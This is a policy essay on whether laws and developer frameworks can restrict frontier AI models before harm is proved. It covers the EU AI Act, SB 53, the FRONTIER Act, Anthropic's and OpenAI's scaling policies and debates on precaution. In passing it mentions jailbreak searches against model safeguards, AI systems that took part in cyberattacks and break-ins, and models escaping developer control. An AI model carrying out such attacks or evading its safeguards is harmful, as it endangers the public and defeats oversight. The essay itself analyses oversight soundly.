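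The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk without proof of harm, but it must first evaluate the model and arrive at a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The clause on the harsher power to restrict or recall a model does not repeat this phrase, and only the general condition "where necessary and appropriate" applies to it. A court would probably still require at least as much evidence for a recall as for a demand to reduce risk, since European law expects measures to be proportionate.

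For the virus model, the Commission could ask for the study and run its own tests. If its tests confirmed the result, it would have a good case for restricting the model in Europe. The small study on its own might justify an evaluation but probably not a recall.

It is less certain when the Commission can act. Most of the developer's duties begin when it places a model on the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before then. Lawyers could dispute whether the Commission may restrict an unreleased model. A company could also use the model internally or launch it elsewhere, leaving the Commission little basis to act. A recall would achieve little once a model's weights are public.

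Other European laws can stop a product. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority suspected OpenAI of breaching privacy law and quickly ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI then withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month. A regulator does not need a special rule on precaution if it has an ordinary legal ground and the power to issue a provisional order.

### California and New York: disclosure before release

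California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does not mention precaution. The legislature's findings refer to developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The law covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under Europe's systemic-risk rules but not SB 53.

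The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model.

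The company in the example would have to describe its assessment of the virus risk, and could then release the model. If its own framework ruled out releasing a model with such results, the release would break the law, because SB 53 makes a company's published promises enforceable. But the state attorney general would have to prove the violation, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company these duties cover. SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to order the model off the market.

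New York came closer to a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the prohibition. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this deadline with the tiered deadlines in California and in the European code of practice. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.

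Disclosure laws still matter for precaution, because a government cannot act early on a risk it does not know about. In the example, SB 53 might be the reason anyone outside the company learned of the virus study. Other laws would determine what officials could do with that knowledge.

### Federal review without a power to block

The US federal government has no statute on frontier models, so it has relied on agreements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days, in which companies could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

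The review may be less voluntary in practice than it is under the order. In July, Hess (2026) listed this as an open question in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, along with how the review would work and which models counted as frontier. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what triggered a review or how much evidence would count against a model.

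On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on the first deadlines under a separate accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that developers are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, also accepted January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to a news report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company could still release the model even if an auditor who was troubled by the virus study warned its board.

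A voluntary system can still work as long as the government has other ways to put pressure on a company. But a company that objected would have no fixed standard to appeal to, and the public could not be sure that officials applied any standard at all.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists no vote since the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July.

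Under the July text, the largest developers would each have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private auditor. The auditor would judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level and could see unredacted records at any time. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

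The Secretary could then suspend or limit the model's development, release or internal use. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, renewable. The Secretary would have to justify the order, but could issue it first. For the virus model, the two orders together would allow about four and a half months, which might be long enough to repeat the study with more students. That is a sensible precaution, because the restriction lasts only while the question is open, unless officials renew it.

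The Secretary can act only if a catastrophic risk is *imminent*, and it isn't obvious that the virus model creates such a risk. Its release is a month away, but an attack would also need a person with bad intentions, a laboratory and perhaps a year of work. If "imminent" describes the attack, officials would have to wait until it was probably too late to retrieve an open-weight model, but they could act at once if it describes the moment after which nobody can undo the risk. A law meant for irreversible releases should specify which meaning applies.

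The July text also covers only models above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so a dangerous model may in time fall below the threshold. The rule protects small developers from false alarms but accepts more missed harms, and officials could not lower the threshold to catch those harms without another act of Congress.

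Other bills go further. A 2025 bill would prohibit the release of an advanced model, including an open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A Senate draft from September 2026 included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

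*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place, which the original FRONTIER Act would not have done.

- Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** keeps the private auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards.
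- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with backers from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

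Of these, only the MONITOR Act would fully reverse the default for the virus model. The company would need a licence, so an inconclusive study would count against the company. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that companies do not feel free to launch a model over the administration's objections.

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, mainly because it would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. They see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

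None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The Democrats won control of the next Congress, so the sponsors have good reason to reintroduce their bills.

### Anthropic's draft: proof before a judge

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Its threshold for harm is much like California's. According to the summary in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping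 its developer's control.

Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophe and puts the burden on the government. The important difference is that the Secretary can stop a model under FRONTIER and defend the decision afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and win before it could stop anything. Unless the judge acted within weeks, the company in the example could release its model during the case.

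The court would also decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Judges assessing a disputed biology study would not have to give extra weight to the people who had tested the model. They would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell them to consider the harm of not blocking the model. If he is right, the court could ignore that harm, which is close to the opposite of precaution.

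Critics also object to the rules for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. That would also weaken the blocking power, since the department would often depend on an evaluator to warn it of a risk. The draft does require evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

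There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a power to stop a company's main product on thin evidence could also be used to punish a company that the administration dislikes. Hashim, who thinks the draft is too weak, accepts that it came from a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". But lawmakers could meet that concern by letting the Secretary issue a short provisional order and having a court review it within days. The judge could still stop an abuse, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime.

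Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson defending the proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After criticism, the company said that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has, like some other AI leaders, supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. The draft fits poorly with that position because it would not let a government hold a model back for reasons short of an imminent catastrophe, which slowing development would require.

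### The lawsuit in San Francisco

No American regulator can stop companies from developing or deploying new AI models. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to do so, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court.

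The lawsuit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad consumer statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint identifies five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

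The statute suits a claim about future harm better than most, although it does not mention precaution. A court can issue an order against anyone who engages in unfair competition or "proposes to engage" in it, so the groups do not have to wait for a disaster, but they carry the burden of proof. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants, whose executives have warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe. These warnings help show that the companies foresaw a danger. Like the expert surveys that Druzin and colleagues cite, they are weaker evidence of how the harm would happen.

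Besides predictions, the complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful acts in which AI systems have already taken part. These acts strengthen the case for some kind of order, though probably a narrower one than the groups want. A judge who finds that a model carried out break-ins can order better safeguards on that model without halting a whole field of research.

The groups face at least two legal obstacles. The first is that a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court eased that rule for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) by holding that an association could sue after diverting staff time to counter a practice it opposed. The second and larger obstacle is that California judges may decline to issue an order that would require them to regulate a complex industry, as an appeal court held in *Desert Healthcare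 District v. PacifiCare* (2001). Supervising a freeze on frontier AI would be an extreme example of such regulation, though the groups can answer that there is no regulator for the court to defer to.

Anthropic's draft would probably have ended a suit like this one. Hashim reports that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin concluded that it would likely make a suspension order harder to get than it is under existing law.

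### Who has to prove what?

Nearly all of these laws and proposals, like the Stockholm Convention, put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. The exceptions are the European rules for high-risk systems, the European presumption about large models, the MONITOR Act, and China's rules for many public chatbots. Developers of those chatbots must pass a security assessment and register before launch, although the checks largely concern political content.

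A law can put the burden of proof on the government and still be precautionary, depending on what the government must prove. Suppose the best estimate is that the virus model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. The government would lose if it had to prove that an attack was likely, but it could easily win if it had to prove only a serious risk, because a 5% chance of 10,000 deaths is serious by any ordinary standard. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both refer to risk, which helps the government, but they add "imminent", which removes much of that advantage. Neither attaches a probability to "imminent", so officials and judges would have as much discretion over the word as the Stockholm Committee has over "likely".

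The developer also holds most of the evidence. In the example, the company designed and ran the virus study and can decide whether to run a bigger one. If the government has the burden of proof and no access to the company's internal evidence, the developer benefits from not investigating risks too closely. Compulsory testing removes that advantage without requiring anyone to prove that a model is safe, so the evaluators' independence matters almost as much as the power to block a release.

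A document's use of the word "precaution" is a poor guide to whether it can be used to stop an AI release before harm is proved. The AI Act allows a model to be taken off the market on a substantiated concern, although it does not use the word. The word does appear in the voluntary code, which provides no power to withdraw a model.

| Instrument | Does it mention precaution? | What triggers action? | Who carries the burden of proof? | Can it block or withdraw a release? |
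|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (apparently not in force in mid-2026) | No | Actual or potential effects on human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Not specified | No; governments must consider bans on some uses |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | No | Sale of a system in a listed category | Developer before sale; authorities afterwards | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | No, only in the voluntary code | Training above 10²⁵ operations or designation; then a serious and substantiated concern | Developer, to escape the classification; Commission, to restrict the model | Yes, in the EU |
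| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | Release of a frontier model, or a safety incident | Attorney general, to show a violation | No; fines only |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Much as in California | State | No; fines only |
| White House review and accord (voluntary) | Unknown; the review framework was unpublished in September | Agreement with the company | Nobody formally | No formal power |
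| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | Apparently not | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, who can act first | Yes, by temporary, renewable order |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Apparently not | Plan to release an advanced model | Developer, in effect | Yes; no release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Apparently not | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Shared between developer and government | Yes |
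| Anthropic's draft (proposal) | Apparently not | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set size | Commerce Department, before a judge | Only by court order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law (suit pending) | No | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, including a proposed one | Plaintiffs | Possibly, by court order |

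## Have AI developers restricted models before harm was shown?

AI developers have several times restricted models before harm was shown, mostly by adding safeguards or limiting who could use them. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with extra protections although their tests had not shown that it was dangerous. The larger restrictions of 2026 mostly responded to hacking skills the developers had already seen in testing. The companies acted under safety frameworks that they wrote and can rewrite, and Anthropic has since dropped the rule behind the clearest case of precaution.

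### How a "cannot rule it out" rule works

Most of these frameworks require the company to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. They are harder to apply when tests don't settle whether a model has reached it. In that case, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, called for the safeguards by default.

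One threshold in the policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's staff had to show that a new model was unlikely to reach this threshold. To do so, they had to work out how someone might misuse the model and produce strong evidence that it lacked the necessary capabilities. They also had to test it without its safety training, since an attacker might bypass that training, and forecast whether further work on the model would change the results.

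If they could not make this case, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. It would apply the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards and check whether the model needed even more. If it could not meet ASL-3 or find an equivalent stopgap, it would withdraw the model.

The study of the virus model in the previous section was inconclusive. Under most of the laws and bills, that would not delay the model's release, but Anthropic's rule would require the company to add protections or produce better evidence.

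The burden of proof is therefore the reverse of the Stockholm Convention's. Wiener's warning about demanding proof of no harm mostly doesn't apply, because Anthropic's staff had to show only that a dangerous capability was unlikely, and if they couldn't, the model was usually released with safeguards. But the rule is this mild only when safeguards work, and it could come close to a ban for models whose weights (the trained parameters) are public. Anthropic noted that such a model might be unable to pass its safeguard tests, because users can easily remove the protections.

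### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, though it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed it. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that later models might.

The restriction was narrow, and the public could still use Opus 4. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with weapons. These targeted long, step-by-step assistance, not single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. The company also made the weights harder to steal, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It reserved the right to remove these protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them.

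Later tests did not settle the question, and Anthropic kept the safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

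Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. According to the company's log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026), it changed the standard on 14 May 2025 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a flaw in the safeguards than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing illustrates a weakness of voluntary rules, which is that a company can loosen them just before they apply.

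OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but treated it as High and called the decision precautionary.

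OpenAI designed its agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a bioweapon, and used other systems to flag suspicious requests for expert review. According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI researcher thought releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". The company later treated one of its GPT-5 models the same way for the same reason.

Outside opinion was divided. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out that the agent performed much like the older model o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had released o3 that April without classing it as High, so the company had either become more cautious about similar results or thought the agent's access to a computer made them more worrying. The critique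 also called the standard for protecting the weights vague and described a claim to have met it as "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

### Claude Mythos: a capability already shown

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to a group of technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing (InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026)). The companies were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

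This restriction was stronger than the one on Opus 4 but less precautionary. Anthropic already knew that the model was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws, as quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It was still uncertain how much damage people would do with it. The company did not need a "cannot rule it out" rule to justify the limit. Its framework did not clearly require the limit either, since the 2025 policy had no binding threshold for hacking and mentioned phased release only as something to consider.

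Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains, both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 hands risky requests to a weaker one, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

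Fable 5's limits on biology were closer to precaution. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, but was "no longer certain" that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. That skill is useful in medicine and might also help someone design a dangerous virus, though nobody had shown that it would. Anthropic redirected most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. It accepted many false alarms so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to give vetted researchers fuller access.

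Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department imposed a much harsher restriction, using export controls to bar foreigners from both models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by shutting off both models for everyone. The export controls thus had nearly the same effect as a power to block the release.

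According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic believed the technique had uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

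Anthropic's objection is compatible with its own use of precaution. Under its rule, the company added safeguards when the evidence was unclear, while the government ordered a product withdrawn without explaining what evidence would allow its return. But this account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which lost sales because of the order, and officials may have known more than they told the company.

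Anthropic has kept the division between the two versions. The newest unrestricted one, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is still available only to vetted organisations.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI's framework has a second level, Critical, above High. A model is Critical in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI is supposed to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

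In August 2026, it had "preliminary evidence" that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. It was also responding to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures it took:

- It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
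- It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller tests.
- It required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even inside the company. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

The extra controls on Astra were precautionary, but the general tightening of security was partly a response to something that had already happened. OpenAI also let some Astra training continue under its strictest security rules. It is unclear whether this fits the framework, because the duty to halt applies when a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI had determined only that Astra might reach it. A duty to halt whenever a developer cannot rule out that level would have removed the ambiguity. OpenAI has since released Astra models, so the pause only delayed them.

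### Have the frameworks become weaker?

Anthropic weakened the part of its framework that matters most here when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if safety measures fell too far behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

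Anthropic also dropped the automatic switch to stricter safeguards. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. It also thinks developers of more dangerous models should still have to make a strong argument that those models are safe, but this is now a recommendation to the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. For its own models, it publishes a report every three to six months on the risks and whether the benefits justify them. An inconclusive test is now one consideration in that judgement.

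Anthropic said it made the change mainly because, if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace of development. It also said that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to build some of the protections that future models would need.

Most promises to delay in the July policy therefore depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

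| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close competitors can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
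| The race is close and some competitors are careless | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Precaution would be most valuable in the last situation, which is also quite likely. Anthropic has kept one check on it, which requires its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the danger relatively small.

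OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

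Both policies are partly reasonable, because withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people if it is already available elsewhere. But every developer can reason this way, so each can cite another's lower standard to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's conditions limit this problem, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

OpenAI has otherwise been adding protections. In May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), and after the Astra pause it promised to expand the framework to cover safeguards during training.

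### What is voluntary precaution worth?

The best argument for voluntary precaution is that it is faster. Both companies had extra biological safeguards in place by July 2025, before California's law took effect and a year before the European Commission could enforce its rules on large models. A developer sees its own test results first and can change its product within days. The quickest of the Stockholm listings described earlier took more than two years.

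Anthropic also says its policy led it to build better classifiers, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The second claim is plausible, since the first company to use a safeguard shows the others that it is practical.

The company that profits from a release also judges the evidence, which is an obvious weakness. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic has replaced firm limits with arguments that only Anthropic itself has to find reasonable, though he would rather it retreat openly than silently.

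How much a company gave up is a better test of its precaution than the wording of its policy. Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent both went on sale with safeguards that affected a small share of what customers wanted to do. Developers gave up more by restricting Mythos Preview and Astra, but they also had stronger evidence of danger. In these cases, companies accepted safeguards that gave up fairly little when the evidence was unclear, but none held back a valuable release for long only because it was unsure whether the model was dangerous.

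The record is also likely to favour the companies, because most of it comes from their own announcements. A developer that ignored an ambiguous test would have little reason to say so. Laws such as California's can make a published framework enforceable, but both companies now address their legal duties in separate documents, so their more ambitious promises may remain voluntary.

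## Is precaution a sound rule when AI's harms are uncertain?

Weak precaution, the rule that governments should not wait for certainty before acting to prevent harm, is sound for AI. But it settles few decisions, because it leaves open whether a particular delay in deployment is justified. Strong precaution, which would keep a model off the market until someone proves it safe, is hard to defend as a general rule because holding a model back can also do harm.

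### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes the best-known argument against strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against any step that might cause serious harm forbids both regulating and not regulating, and can't guide a decision. The OECD's *The PP and innovation*, a chapter from a study of precaution in energy policy, describes this as the principle's "paralysing effect".

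Suppose a new model could help hospitals notice sepsis (a deadly reaction to infection) several hours earlier, but might also help criminals break into computer networks. If the developer releases it, someone may use it in an attack. If a regulator delays it, patients it would have saved may die. Strong precaution forbids both release and delay if the regulator applies it evenly.

People who invoke precaution seldom feel paralysed, and Sunstein thinks this is because they notice only some of the risks. According to a summary of his explanation by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, people hate losses more than they enjoy gains, so they concentrate on what a new technology might destroy and "downplay the foregone benefits" of controlling it. This is plausible for the public, but a company about to launch a product has the opposite problem, because it can see exactly how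 much revenue a delay would cost, while the disaster is only a possibility.

### The case against precaution for AI

In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, published *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, quotes their view that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's "concrete benefits". Castro and McLaughlin drew on the writer Adam Thierer's idea of permissionless innovation. Under this approach, society allows a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and deals with any problems later.

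That position was easier to defend in 2019, before ChatGPT, than it is now that developers have found dangerous hacking skills in their own models. Acting later is also too late if an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous. The position also shares the fault Sunstein finds in strong precaution, because it counts the harm from one kind of error and largely ignores the harm from the other. Kaivanto calls it a mirror image of the most extreme form of precaution.

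*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that risk frameworks based on precaution, including the one in the EU AI Act, were meant for older AI systems that analyse large data sets. These frameworks sort applications by their expected risk and require the riskiest to be tested before sale, much as regulators do with new drugs. Drug regulators know which disease a drug is supposed to treat, but nobody can list in advance what people will do with a large language model, so AEI prefers case-by-case rules for specific applications.

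This is a good argument against sorting general-purpose models by use, but a weaker one against precaution. The AI Act has separate rules for the largest models, based on computing power and capabilities. Rules for specific applications would also miss some of the worst dangers. For example, they would not cover a request to a chatbot for help growing a virus, because the person asking is not using a medical device or a hiring tool.

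### Limiting the rule and the remedy

One reply to Sunstein is to apply precaution only to threats of serious damage. The OECD treats such a threat as a core element of the principle. This limit stops the rule from forbidding everything, since most choices don't threaten serious damage.

Precaution doesn't help when both deploying an AI model and delaying it are dangerous. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can help attackers exploit them and help defenders fix them. Restricting the rule to irreversible harm settles the choice only if the irreversible harms on one side are much larger or more likely, and then the decision depends mostly on the size of the harm. Although a government can end a delay but cannot recall an open-weight model, the deaths of sepsis patients while a model is delayed are irreversible too.

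A better reply is that regulators can decide how and under what conditions a technology is used, instead of only approving or forbidding it. The OECD imagines a modern regulator who knows about global warming and must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. Forbidding the engine would have prevented a great deal of damage, but also the escape from general poverty that industry made possible. The regulator could instead allow it in small trials, monitor its effects and review the permission regularly.

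A similar case arose with bacon in the 1970s. Scientists had found that nitrites, the preservatives in cured meat, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning, so both banning and allowing them carried a risk of death. In 1978, as Hansen and Tickner recount, the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Residual nitrite in cured meat eventually fell by about four-fifths with no loss of protection against botulism.

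Regulators were lucky that a partial measure worked so well for nitrites, and one may not always be available for AI. Giving a hacking model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is a similar compromise, but it works only while the developer controls who has access.

These replies keep precaution from causing paralysis by making it more like ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, so one might ask why a special principle is still needed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that it is far from clear how to decide rationally when important information is missing and the stakes are high, and presents precaution as one proposal for how to do so.

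### Can precaution and innovation go together?

Some critics of precaution have proposed their own rule, the innovation principle. The European Risk Forum, an industry group, put it forward in 2013 and asked European Union institutions to assess how each new policy would affect innovation. The OECD describes it as a regulatory approach with no legal basis, although many policy documents refer to it.

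Kaivanto argues that weak versions of the precautionary principle and the innovation principle are compatible, because each directs regulators to consider losses they might otherwise overlook. The precautionary principle draws attention to missed harms, and the innovation principle to the losses from false alarms, including the benefits people miss out on when a useful product never spreads.

The argument relies on signal detection theory, a method for making decisions with imperfect tests. Imagine that a regulator can give each AI model a danger score and must choose a cut-off above which to restrict it. The best cut-off depends on the ratio of two expected costs:

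(chance the model is harmless × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (chance the model is harmful × cost of a missed harm)

If this ratio is very small, the best cut-off is so low that practically every model exceeds it. The regulator should then restrict the model without waiting for its score, in line with weak precaution. If the ratio is very large, the regulator should allow the model without waiting, in line with the innovation principle. For ratios in between, the decision depends on the score, and Kaivanto advises regulators to wait and monitor.

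How lopsided the expected losses must be depends on how good the test is. Suppose a harmful model would outscore a harmless one 92% of the time. With the tolerance Kaivanto uses as an illustration, the expected loss from a missed harm must be about 1,500 times that from a false alarm before the regulator should ignore the score and restrict the model. If the harmful model would score higher only 64% of the time, about four times is enough. A worse test therefore gives the regulator more reason to act on the expected losses alone, whether that means restricting the model or allowing it.

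This may help explain why arguments about AI are so polarised. People who don't trust the tests at all will base their conclusions entirely on their own view of the possible losses. Some will want to stop AI development and others will want to remove every restriction, even if both groups reason correctly from what they believe.

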